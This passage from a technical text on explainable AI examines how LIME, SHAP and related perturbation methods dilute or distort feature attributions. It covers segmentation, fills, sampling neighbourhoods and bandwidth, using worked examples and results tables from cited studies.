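DSEG-LIME's second level is an example of coarse-to-fine refinement, which uses queries on small segments only where a coarse run found something. In one of Knab and colleagues' examples, EfficientNetB4 classified a cross between a horse and a zebra as a zebra. One level of segments highlighted the whole animal, and the second level picked out the areas with zebra-like markings.

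But splitting a segment can dilute the evidence again. Suppose the coarse run gives an airliner a coefficient near 1, and the model needs all eight of its parts to recognise it. If the second run hides each part with probability one half, each part gets a coefficient of 1/128. This may help explain why DSEG's scores fell at the second level, though smaller segments may also have made the altered images stranger.

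The second run would work better if it kept the rest of the image visible and varied only the eight parts. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to show or hide them, so the budget for one DSEG run would cover every combination. The user could then use the same outputs to calculate the coefficient for any keep probability and the effect of hiding each part alone.

Refinement can also miss evidence at the start. If a coarse segment contains one part that raises the score and another that lowers it by the same amount, its coefficient may be near zero, and the program will never split it.

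Another option is to redraw the segment boundaries repeatedly, so that they don't always cut the pattern in the same way. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) divided each sound clip's spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time) into 25 rectangular blocks, redrew the blocks 300 times and tested 32 masks for each division. They were studying how masking affects classifiers, and 9,600 queries per clip would be a lot of computation for routine explanations.

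### Which segments to hide together

Sampling schemes with the same average keep probability can differ in how many segments they hide in each sample. With a fair coin and many segments, almost every sample has about half its segments hidden. Rashid and colleagues proposed stratified sampling to correct this imbalance. For each sample, the program draws a keep probability uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps each segment independently with that probability. Every number of visible segments, from none to all d, is then equally likely.

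The new samples would normally change what the regression measures. To prevent this, Rashid and colleagues multiply the weight of a sample with k visible segments by

(d + 1) × C(d,k) / 2^d.

This is the probability of getting k visible segments with a fair coin, divided by the probability under stratified sampling. The method still uses 1,000 queries.

On the hyena photograph described earlier, stratified sampling kept highlighting the same area as the number of segments rose from 50 to 200. Across 150 ImageNet photographs, it produced a wider range of model outputs than standard LIME, the coefficients differed more from one another, and the surrogate fitted its samples better on average. The two methods gave similar maps when standard LIME already had a good spread of outputs.

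These results are harder to interpret than they look, because the correction removes most of the influence of the newly added samples. With 72 segments, it gives a sample with 54 visible segments about one ten-thousandth of the weight of a sample with 36. In the limit of many samples, the coefficients are the same as with a fair coin, so each segment in an eight-segment conjunction still gets a coefficient of about 1/128.

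The unequal weights also make the estimates noisier. A standard measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, 1,000 stratified samples are equivalent to about 206 equally weighted ones for 72 segments. For 200 segments they are equivalent to about 125, which is fewer than the number of coefficients. A regression with this few effective samples can fit closely and produce widely varying coefficients by chance. The stable location of the hyena map suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation, but Rashid and colleagues did not test whether the highlighted regions were the right ones.

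Leaving out the correction would change what the surrogate estimates. With many segments, it would give each part of an eight-segment conjunction about 0.067, the same as LIME for text, which also varies how much it hides. Fitting a separate regression at each keep probability and averaging the coefficients would give the Shapley value, 0.125. Rashid and colleagues mention equal weighting and separate regressions as possibilities but tested neither.

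If the parts of a pattern lie next to each other, the program can also hide neighbouring segments together. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) cut recordings into 100-millisecond segments and hid contiguous blocks of one, three or five segments until 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the recording was gone. Each explanation used 3,000 queries, divided about equally among the nine combinations of block size and percentage hidden.

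Blocks make it more likely that a whole sound survives. If the program hides a share h of a long recording in randomly placed blocks of b segments, a run of L segments stays fully visible with probability of about

(1 − h)^((L + b − 1)/b).

At h = 0.4, a sound lasting eight segments stays intact in about 1.7 per cent of samples if the program hides segments individually, and in about 29 per cent if it hides them in blocks of five. Blocks also help when neighbouring segments are redundant, because they hide both of two adjacent segments in about 34 per cent of samples instead of 16 per cent, which makes the model's reaction to losing both easier to see. A higher keep probability would help only with evidence that needs several segments to be present together.

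However, blocks make it harder to separate the effects of neighbouring segments in the regression, so the edges of an event blur. They also help little with a pattern whose parts are far apart. Bolaños and colleagues pooled the nine settings in their main results, so those results don't show how much the blocks contributed. They found that the explanations matched the known times of sound events well above chance.

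### What to put in the hidden segments

A poor replacement for a hidden segment can hide an effect or create one. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) describe a hair-colour classifier whose predictions shifted towards "black hair" when hidden segments were filled with black. Replacing real hair with black may therefore change a "black hair" prediction very little, making the hair look unimportant. A black patch elsewhere in the image could add false evidence for black hair.

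Audio has the same problem. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (Mishra, Benetos and colleagues, 2020) showed that explanations of a singing-voice detector changed with what filled the hidden regions. García-Peguinho and colleagues then tested three fills on 1,100 clips and three classifiers, and none was neutral. One classifier, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, labelled a clip replaced entirely by zeros "silence" with a confidence of 0.61. When each frequency's average level replaced the clip, the classifier's top label was "mains hum" for 857 of the 1,100 clips. It usually labelled random noise "white noise".

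They also measured how the scores for all 527 sound classes moved as more of the original clip became visible. If the surrogate's additive assumption held for every class, the scores would move on average along a straight line from the filled clip to the original. Between 41 and 77 per cent of the movement was at right angles to that line. For two of the three classifiers, this sideways movement peaked when about half of the clip was hidden, as it is in most fair-coin samples. Some of the sideways movement may reflect the remaining sounds rather than the fill, and movement across 527 classes does not necessarily distort the explanation of one class. The result is still a reason to prefer samples that hide less.

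The best fill seems to depend on the model. Bolaños and colleagues got better explanations with noise for a model that counted drum hits, and with zeros for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer. Training may partly explain this. García-Peguinho and colleagues compared two versions of one network, one of them trained on spectrograms with zeroed-out stretches. When most of the clip was hidden, zeros caused much less sideways movement in that version.

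For images, a generative model can fill the hidden segments with something plausible. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, began with a photograph of a band-aid. LIME failed to rank the band-aid first with any of the eight simple fills they tried, including black and several average colours. Their method, LILI, ranked it first using LaMa, a network that reconstructs missing parts of photographs.

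Inpainting can restore the object it is meant to hide. When Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips, LaMa rebuilt them from traces left at the edges of the segment. The classifier still recognised them, so the segment would have looked unimportant. Extending the hidden area by eight pixels removed the traces, and the classifier's confidence fell sharply. However, this extension also hides a strip of the neighbouring segments, so the attributions of adjacent segments partly mix.

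Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with standard LIME and with LIME-G, an older inpainting method, on 100 ImageNet photographs. An explanation does better on their main score if the classifier can recognise the object from a small crop around the highlighted region. Lower scores are better, and the averages were −1.82 for LILI with a three-pixel extension, −1.63 for LIME and between −1.64 and −1.74 for LIME-G. LILI's advantage over LIME is equivalent to a crop about 17 per cent smaller at the same confidence. Scores varied much more than this between images, so the gain is modest.

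LILI was also slightly less consistent between runs than LIME. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, LIME scored 0.89, LILI 0.85 and LIME-G 0.72. LILI's fill for one segment depends on which others are hidden, which may add variation. All three methods query the classifier about 1,000 times, but LILI also runs the inpainting network for each sample. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LILI and 4 with LIME.

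Grey patches are a particular problem when explaining deepfake detectors, because a grey patch on a face is itself an obvious manipulation. Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, replaced hidden segments with pieces of a nearly identical image that the detector classifies as real. To make this image, their program adds small random changes to the deepfake, measures how the detector's score changes, and adjusts the pixels in the direction that moves the score towards "real". It stops when the detector's classification changes or after 80 rounds. LIME then mixes segments from the deepfake and the altered copy.

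The researchers tested four types of manipulation from the FaceForensics++ dataset, with 1,270 images of each. To score an explanation, they attacked only its highest-ranked segments and measured how often the detector still recognised the deepfake. Lower accuracy means those segments mattered more to the detector's decision.

| Manipulation | Accuracy before attack | LIME, top segment | Variant, top segment | LIME, top three | Variant, top three |
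|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes (face replaced) | 0.978 | 0.735 | 0.673 | 0.245 | 0.205 |
| Face2Face (expression transferred) | 0.977 | 0.803 | 0.784 | 0.484 | 0.392 |
| FaceSwap (face transferred) | 0.982 | 0.864 | 0.790 | 0.559 | 0.378 |
| NeuralTextures (mouth altered) | 0.924 | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.197 | 0.056 |

The variant did better in every case, by 10.5 percentage points on average when the results for the top two segments are included. These figures measure how vulnerable the chosen segments are to attack, not how well they overlap with the manipulated area. Evidence about overlap comes from four example images, in which the variant appeared to outline the altered regions more accurately. The same change improved SHAP but gave mixed results for two other explanation methods.

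The test may be somewhat circular, because the variant builds its fill with the same kind of attack that the test uses. Tsigos and colleagues point out that one attack changes the whole image and the other only the selected segments. The two procedures therefore differ, but both still favour places where small adversarial changes sway the detector. Ademi and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary fills. Explanations scored best when the test replaced pixels with the same fill used to produce the explanation.

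The variant requires considerably more computation than LIME. Tsigos and colleagues report 200 model inferences per image for LIME and 2,081 for the variant, with computing time rising from 4.4 to 20.8 seconds. They set LIME to use 2,000 perturbed images, so the 200 inferences are probably batches of ten. If so, LIME used 2,000 queries, and the search for the altered image added at least 1,881.

POMELO, the method that Ademi and colleagues propose, uses generative models to produce 800 realistic variations of the whole face instead of hiding segments. The surrogate then relates the classifier's output to how much each segment changed. Ademi and colleagues note that random masks rarely change all of a person's hair at once, which is the redundancy problem again. POMELO's explanations overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the hair. But features that vary together in the training data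 also change together in the samples. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that if every blond person in the data had blue eyes, POMELO would highlight the eyes as well as the hair. It could do so even if the classifier ignored the eyes.

Realistic replacements can also blur explanations of text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to replace the hidden words so that every sample is a fluent sentence. It needs 20 classifier queries and one call to the language model, compared with LIME's default of 5,000 queries. On 150 short texts, however, its rankings agreed better than LIME's with the words people had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.68 against LIME's 0.51 for sentiment, 0.63 against 0.34 for hate speech and 0.60 against 0.26 for grammatical errors.

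LIME's scores on the last two tasks are so far below chance that noise alone can't explain them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. LIME-LLM also concentrates its masking on words already expected to matter, and instructs the language model to make half of the samples change the prediction. Some of the agreement with people may therefore reflect the words the language model treats as important. Mihaila and colleagues observe that fluent replacements often alter whole phrases, which spreads importance across neighbouring words. On sentiment, LIME-LLM identified individual words less precisely than integrated gradients, although its overall ranking was slightly better.

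## Neighbourhoods that mix different behaviours, and how to narrow them

Averaging can weaken local evidence even when the masks don't break anything. In the lender's example, better segments or fills would not have corrected the coefficient for a second credit card, because that coefficient is an average over applicants the model treats in different ways.

### A model with a switch

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study this problem with a model of six features, each independent and uniform between −1 and 1:

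f(X) = X₁ + X₂ if X₆ ≤ 0, and X₃ + X₄ if X₆ > 0.

For an input with x₆ = −0.5, the output is x₁ + x₂. Changing x₃ or x₄ has no effect, so a user might expect features 3 and 4 to get attributions of zero.

To find the Shapley values, reveal the features in random order and average over the ones still hidden. Every feature has a mean of zero, so revealing x₁ changes the expected output by x₁ times the probability that the model is using features 1 and 2. That probability is 1 if x₆ is already known and 1/2 if it is still hidden. Since x₆ comes before x₁ in half of all orders,

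φ₁ = ½ × x₁ + ½ × ½x₁ = 0.75x₁.

Revealing x₃ has no effect if x₆ is already known, and changes the expected output by ½x₃ if it is not:

φ₃ = ½ × 0 + ½ × ½x₃ = 0.25x₃.

An active feature therefore keeps three quarters of its effect, and an inactive one gets a quarter of the effect it would have on the other side of the switch. This can reverse the ranking. If the active features x₁ and x₂ are 0.2 and the inactive features x₃ and x₄ are 0.9, the active ones get 0.15 each and the inactive ones get 0.225 each.

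Explanations are less accurate for inputs in rare regions. If the input's side of the switch has probability r, then by the same argument an active feature receives (1 + r)/2 of its effect and an inactive one receives (1 − r)/2. For a region containing 10 per cent of the data, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45.

Extra switches weaken the evidence further. Suppose a feature affects the output only when k independent switches are all set one way, each with even odds. Its Shapley value is then (2 − 2⁻ᵏ)/(k + 1) of its effect, or 0.47 for three switches and 0.33 for five. Tabular LIME with equal weights gives 2⁻ᵏ, or 0.125 and 0.03. Each added switch halves the LIME value, just as each added segment does in a conjunction of image segments.

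Amoukou and Brunel consider models that are linear within each of several box-shaped regions, again with independent features. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is a sum of contributions from all the regions, including those that do not contain the input. Another region can contribute whenever the features that separate it from the input are still hidden, because their replacement values may fall inside it. If a feature does not help set the region boundaries, each region's contribution is proportional to the feature's coefficient there.

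They describe the features that wrongly receive credit as irrelevant both locally and globally, but by "globally" they mean only that these features don't define any boundary. A feature that has a coefficient of zero everywhere and plays no role in the boundaries still gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, so the misplaced credit goes to features the model uses elsewhere. A defender of Shapley values could reply that this credit is reasonable when the comparison is with the whole population. Many neural networks are also linear within regions, but those regions are generally not boxes, so the theorem does not apply directly to these networks.

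Amoukou and Brunel offer experiments on LIME but no theorem, though the switching model is simple enough to work out by hand. With equal weights, LIME gives each of the four features half of its effect, because half of the samples fall on each side of the switch. At the default bandwidth for six columns, a sample whose x₆ falls in a different bin from the input's keeps 0.86 of its weight. The active features then get 0.52 of their effect and the inactive ones 0.48, so LIME barely distinguishes them.

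### Grouping inputs that the model treats alike

Amoukou and Brunel's remedy, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), averages only over inputs for which the same features matter. It has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For every data point, record how much the prediction error rises when each feature is missing.
3. Cluster the data points by these lists of error increases.
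4. Average the increases within each cluster, and give a new input the averages of the cluster nearest to it.

When x₆ ≤ 0 in the switching model, leaving out feature 1 raises the squared error by x₁², which averages 1/3. The average increases for the six features are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3) on that side of the switch and (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) on the other. These lists are easy to tell apart, but the raw inputs are harder to cluster because only x₆ separates the two sides and the other five features act as noise.

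Amoukou and Brunel tested this on the switching model and two more complicated ones, averaging the results over 50 runs. For an input with k active features, they measured what share of those features appeared among the k highest-ranked. They left the switching features out of the comparison.

| Method | Switching model | With squares and square roots | With products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
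| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LOCO (one average for all the data) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

LIME's 0.53 fits the nearly even split calculated above. The 0.41 for Shapley values is puzzling, because if active features keep 0.75 of their effect and inactive ones get 0.25, exact Shapley values should place an active feature in the top two of the four about 80 per cent of the time. The experiment used an exact algorithm, so sampling noise doesn't explain the gap. The derivation is probably a better guide than the table to how Shapley values behave here.

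R-LOCO depends on finding good clusters. If a cluster lies entirely within one region, the attributions of features that don't define the boundaries depend only on the model's behaviour in that region. If the cluster includes points from other regions, the resulting error is proportional to their share of the cluster. Amoukou and Brunel also describe a model whose regions the clustering cannot separate. The model outputs X₂ when X₁ is positive and −X₂ when X₁ is negative, so the squared errors are the same on both sides. Adding the signed errors to each list solves the problem in this example.

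R-LOCO was tested on two real datasets by replacing the highest-ranked features with zeros and measuring how much the model's error grew. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO's choices increased the error more than any other method's. On the California housing data, this was true only for the first three features.

R-LOCO needs a dataset with outputs but does not have to query the model on new inputs. For the housing data, training took 33.5 seconds and the explanations then took 0.03 seconds, compared with 34.7 seconds in total for LIME. R-LOCO's explanations are less specific, though, because every input in a cluster gets the same attributions. These attributions measure lost accuracy and do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. A surrogate that branches on x₆ could represent the switch directly.

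### Gaussian sampling explains a blurred copy of the model

Some versions of LIME skip the binning and sample around the input itself. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) analysed one such version, which they call continuous LIME (C-LIME). It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the sampling radius, to every feature, then fits an ordinary linear regression to the model's outputs, weighting all samples equally.

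They compared C-LIME with SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient (its slope with respect to each feature) over the same kind of noisy samples. They proved that the two methods give the same explanation in expectation. For feature i, both give

cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²,

where a is a noisy copy of the input. The proof uses Stein's lemma, which turns the covariance between a Gaussian variable and a function of it into an average slope.

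Let f_σ(x) be the model's average output over copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. C-LIME's coefficients are the model's average slopes at those copies, which equal the slopes of f_σ at x. C-LIME therefore explains a smoothed version of the model, in which any detail much narrower than σ has nearly disappeared.

For example, suppose a model of one feature outputs a bump of width w = 0.1:

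f(x) = exp(−x² / 2w²).

Blurring a Gaussian bump with Gaussian noise gives a wider, lower bump:

f_σ(x) = [w / √(w² + σ²)] × exp(−x² / 2(w² + σ²)).

At a sampling radius of 1, the peak falls from 1 to 0.1/√1.01, or about 0.0995. The slope reported in the explanation falls much further.

| Sampling radius σ | Height of the peak | Size of the slope at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the model itself) | 1 | 6.07 |
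| 0.05 | 0.89 | 4.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 2.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At a radius of 1, C-LIME's estimate is about one six-hundredth of the true slope, and taking more samples would only make the estimate of this small number more precise. If the bump is equally narrow in several features, the peak shrinks by the same factor for each feature, to about 0.01 for two features and 0.001 for three.

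Some blurring can be useful. A network's slope may fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and SmoothGrad averages these fluctuations out. But averaging can also remove a real but narrow pattern, so the radius has to be larger than the scale of the fluctuations and smaller than the scale of the pattern.

### Giving nearby reference data more weight

KernelSHAP normally fills hidden features with values from background rows, all with equal weight. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives each row a weight of

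exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the row and the input, measured over the hidden features. The value of a mask becomes the weighted average of the model's outputs, and the rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same. LIME's weights for masks count how many features have changed, but these weights also take account of how far each one has moved.

Their example is a model that outputs 2x₂² when x₁ is positive and −x₂² otherwise, with both features drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x₂ = 2, the output is 8 on one side of the boundary at x₁ = 0 and −4 on the other. They argue that feature 1 should matter more when x₁ is close to zero, because a small change could then flip the output. Standard SHAP and LIME give feature 1 a constant attribution on each side, regardless of the distance to the boundary.

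The attributions are easy to calculate. Let P be the weighted chance that a replacement for x₁ is positive, and E the weighted average of x₂² among the replacements. For an input with positive x₁, revealing x₁ raises the expected output by 3(1 − P)E if x₂ is hidden and by 3(1 − P) × 4 if it is known. The Shapley value is the average of these two,

φ₁ = 1.5 × (1 − P) × (E + 4).

Equal weights give P = 0.5 and E = 1, so the attribution φ₁ is 3.75 at every positive x₁. With σ² = 0.5, φ₁ is 4.35 at x₁ = 0.1, 0.37 at x₁ = 1 and 0.002 at x₁ = 2.

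Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also fitted a local linear model to this example. When x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, the linear model gave feature 2 a clearly positive attribution, even though the feature lowers the output there. This happened because the fit spanned the jump and the steeper side dominated it. Neighbourhood SHAP avoids this error because it does not assume that the model being explained is linear near the input.

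On real data, standard SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution for a prediction of daily bike rentals on a hot day, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow bandwidth gave it a negative one. This makes sense if warm weather encourages cycling but extreme heat discourages it. The supporting evidence is thin, because the correlation between temperature and rentals was +0.47 across the whole dataset but only −0.08 among days of similar temperature, and both figures describe the data rather than the model.

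They also applied the idea to a network that recognised handwritten digits, comparing each "8" with a background of only threes and eights. This narrower background concentrated the attributions around the pen strokes. Altering the pixels marked by the narrower explanation changed the prediction slightly more than altering those marked by the broader one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

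Changing the bandwidth requires no new model queries, because it only reweights the existing outputs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths. This plot can also serve as a test for dilution.

A narrow bandwidth makes the attributions small, because they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction in the neighbourhood. This difference approaches zero as the neighbourhood shrinks around the input. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest dividing the attributions by the sum of their absolute values before comparing bandwidths. This restores the scale but also magnifies any noise.

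Few background rows may be close enough to the input to contribute much, especially when there are many features. Suppose the features are independent and standard normal, the input is at their centre and σ² = 0.5. Each hidden feature then multiplies the effective number of rows by 0.6, so hiding ten features reduces it from 2,000 to about 12. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also warn that ordinary distances can mislead in high dimensions.

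### Drawing the samples close to the input

Another way to narrow the neighbourhood is to draw nearby samples instead of drawing distant ones and giving them little weight. Tan and colleagues took this approach in GLIME, which they proposed to remedy the instability they had measured in LIME.

One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each image segment with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and gives all samples equal weight. With unlimited samples, it converges to the same explanation as LIME with Tan and colleagues' weight formula. It needs far fewer samples to get there. Their bound on the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of segments for LIME, but only with its fifth power, apart from a logarithmic factor, for GLIME-Binomial.

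The method amounts to choosing a keep probability, q. A σ of 5 gives q = 0.51, a σ of 1 gives 0.73 and a σ of 0.5 gives 0.98. For a conjunction of eight segments, each coefficient is q⁷, which is 0.009, 0.11 and 0.88 respectively. Narrowing the neighbourhood this way recovers the conjunction but, like any high keep probability, hides redundant evidence.

At LIME's default σ of 0.25, the formula gives each segment a probability of about one in nine million of being hidden. With 40 segments and 2,000 samples, the chance that even one segment is hidden in the whole set is less than 1 per cent. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME-Binomial gives stable explanations at this setting with only 200 to 400 samples. If their code follows the printed formula, nearly every sample is a copy of the original image, and the explanation is stable only because the samples hardly vary.

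Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of hiding segments, so it needs no fill. In Tan and colleagues' tests on photographs, it was also more stable than LIME. Its linear surrogates fitted much better than LIME's, which explained almost none of the variation in the model's outputs at a σ of 0.25 or 0.5. But a linear model usually fits better over a smaller neighbourhood, so part of this improvement comes from the task being easier.

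*S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that LIME fits a constant when the bandwidth is very narrow. For a random forest's predictions about wines, all of LIME's coefficients became zero at a bandwidth of 0.1.

The s-LIME method fades segments instead of hiding them completely. For each segment, it draws a number z uniformly between 1 − σ and 1, then mixes the original segment with black in the proportions z and 1 − z. For tabular data, it adds Gaussian noise to the columns. It weights all samples equally. As σ shrinks, every sample still changes every segment slightly, and the coefficients approach the model's gradient.

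Fading can recover a conjunction if the model responds gradually. Suppose the output is the product of the z values of p segments. When the segments fade independently, the coefficient of each is the average product of the others:

βⱼ = (1 − σ/2)^(p−1).

For eight segments, this is 1/128 at σ = 1, the same as LIME's coefficient. It rises to 0.70 at σ = 0.1 and approaches 1 as σ approaches zero. A detector that switches off only when a segment is completely black would not react to slight fading, so all its coefficients would be zero.

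For each method, Gaudel and colleagues chose the σ that gave the best average fit, then compared the methods by R², the share of the model's variation that the surrogate reproduces.

| Data and model | LIME | s-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, AlexNet | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| MNIST digits, VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Engine noise (FordA), ResNet | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Criminal records (Compas), small neural network | 0.31 | 0.79 |
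| Criminal records (Compas), random forest | 0.30 | 0.30 |

R² has the same weakness here as in the GLIME comparison, but Gaudel and colleagues also ran a more direct test, using a logistic regression on the Compas data for which they knew which features the model used. S-LIME found all of them, while LIME found 52 per cent on average.

The method is of little use for random forests and decision trees, because their outputs are constant between jumps and their gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. It does not work for text either, because a word cannot be partly present.

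### Sampling around the decision boundary

The methods above keep the samples centred on the input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) argued in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that the input is the wrong place to centre them if the user wants to know what separates one class from another. Near a confidently classified input, every sample may have the same label.

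They illustrated the problem with a random forest trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. LIME produced lines with similar slopes for three inputs in different places, although the nearest part of the boundary ran in a different direction for each. Features that mattered across the whole dataset had masked those that mattered locally.

Their method searches outwards from the input in growing spheres until it finds a point with a different label. It then draws samples uniformly within a fixed radius of that point and fits the surrogate to them. To test it, they measured how well each surrogate reproduced the model's labels in a small sphere around the original input. They scored this with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tried LIME with a narrower bandwidth, tuned for each dataset.

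| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower bandwidth | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the four real datasets, narrowing the bandwidth changed the score by no more than 0.03, while moving the samples raised it by a further 0.09 to 0.15. This supports the view that reweighting distant samples is a poor substitute for drawing useful ones. But the test somewhat favours the new method, because LIME fits the model's probabilities while the score measures agreement with the model's labels.

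The explanation describes what would change the label at the nearest boundary, which may not be what determines the probability at the input. For example, the smallest change that would get an applicant approved might be to their debt, even if they were rejected mainly for low income.

*ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation; Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach with adversarial attacks, which search for the smallest change that alters a model's prediction. It first adds a little noise to the input to create a set of neighbours. For each neighbour, one attack pushes it just across the boundary, and another pushes the result just back again. The two end points form a pair on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all the pairs.

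This gives the surrogate equal numbers of samples on both sides of the boundary, which random sampling may not do. It also addresses a weakness in judging surrogates by local agreement. If every point near the input has the same label, many lines can reproduce those labels, including ones that run in a completely different direction from the real boundary.

Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six tabular datasets with three kinds of neural network, making 18 combinations. ABLE had higher fidelity than LIME, GLIME and two other variants in 16 of them, and ranked best for stability in 12. They tried four attack algorithms for each combination, so if the count uses the best of the four, it somewhat overstates ABLE's advantage.

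Each pair requires two searches, and the explanation can only be as good as the attacks. Some attacks also need the model's gradient, which a user who can only submit inputs and read outputs lacks. Like Laugel and colleagues' method, ABLE explains the nearby boundary rather than the score.

### Choosing more informative samples

A fixed neighbourhood can also give more information if the program chooses its samples carefully. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) propose EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations) in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. They argue that GLIME samples too close to the input, while other methods select uncertain samples regardless of their distance from it.

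EAGLE fits a Bayesian linear surrogate, which gives a margin of uncertainty for each coefficient as well as an estimate. It starts with a few random samples, then draws a pool of candidates near the input and scores each candidate z by

π(z) × zᵀVz,

where π(z) is its proximity weight and V is the matrix describing the current uncertainty of the coefficients. The score is high for a sample that is close to the input and would reduce this uncertainty a lot. EAGLE queries the model on the best candidates, updates the surrogate and repeats until it has used up its budget.

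Chugh and colleagues prove that the information gained grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, so early queries help much more than later ones. In their experiments on images and tables, their method's explanations agreed more closely across repeated runs than those of GLIME and several other methods.

EAGLE reduces noise, but its selection rule does not correct for mixed behaviour. The matrix V depends on the samples' positions and weights, not on the model's outputs, so in the switching model the rule would choose samples the same way whether or not the model's behaviour changed at x₆ = 0. The theory also assumes that the model is linear in the neighbourhood apart from random noise, which rules out a switch. EAGLE could estimate a diluted coefficient more efficiently and report a small margin of uncertainty around it.

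### When the neighbourhood is too small

The switching model shows both a benefit and a drawback of narrowing the neighbourhood. For the earlier input, with x₆ = −0.5, x₁ = x₂ = 0.2 and x₃ = x₄ = 0.9, C-LIME gives each active feature a coefficient equal to the share of samples that stay on the input's side of the switch, and each inactive feature a coefficient equal to the share that cross it. The coefficient of x₆ is the jump in the output, 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, times the density of samples at the switch.

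| Sampling radius σ | Features 1 and 2 (active) | Features 3 and 4 (inactive) | Feature 6 (the switch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00002 |

At a radius of 0.1, the explanation describes the model's behaviour at this input almost perfectly. But it no longer shows that x₆ matters, even though moving x₆ past zero would raise the output from 0.4 to 1.8. No radius in the table both separates the active features cleanly from the inactive ones and shows the switch at full strength.

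If the radius is small enough, the surrogate can become constant. This happens for a random forest when all the samples fall between two jumps, and it can happen when a service rounds its outputs. If a model's slope is 1 and the service reports two decimal places, a radius of 0.001 will usually produce the same number for every sample, so all the coefficients will be zero.

A smaller radius also makes noise in the model's outputs more damaging. If the noise has standard deviation s, the standard error of a C-LIME coefficient from n samples is about s/(σ√n). Cutting the radius σ to a tenth therefore requires a hundred times as many samples for the same precision.

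For a smooth model without noise, a small radius can have the opposite effect. Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound on the number of samples needed that grows as the radius approaches zero, but in their experiments on company bankruptcies, C-LIME converged faster at smaller radii. They suspect the bound is too pessimistic because it covers the worst case. A smooth function is also nearly linear over a small area, so explanations fitted to different sets of samples differ little.

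Explanations of similar inputs can still differ more at a small radius. Agarwal and colleagues show that, as the input moves, C-LIME's explanation can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, so halving the radius doubles this limit. If the model behaves differently at the two inputs, the explanations ought to differ, though users may see this as instability.

The bandwidth can determine the sign of an attribution. Amoukou and Brunel used LIME to explain a random forest's predictions on a German credit dataset, with the median distance between data points as the bandwidth. Halving that bandwidth changed the sign of a fifth of the coefficients.

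The best radius can also vary between inputs. When Gaudel and colleagues explained a deep network's classifications of three star-brightness curves, s-LIME fitted best at a σ of 0.0001 for one curve, 0.003 for another and 0.02 for the third. Any single default would have been off by a large factor for at least one curve.

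## Replacing the single additive average

Better segments, fills and neighbourhoods change the samples, but the surrogate is still a sum with one number per segment. Such a sum cannot represent a pattern that affects the output only when all its parts are present. Other methods fit a surrogate richer than a sum, search for a set of segments instead of scoring each one, or avoid averaging all the responses together.

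### Decision trees

A decision tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests and gives a fixed output at the end of each path. Eight tests are enough to reproduce the eight-segment detector exactly. The tree checks the segments in turn, giving 0 at the first hidden one and 1 only if all eight are visible. The intact image follows the path to 1, so a user who reads that path sees all eight segments listed and can tell that hiding any of them would change the output to 0. A linear surrogate gives eight coefficients of 0.008, which don't show that the segments depend on one another.

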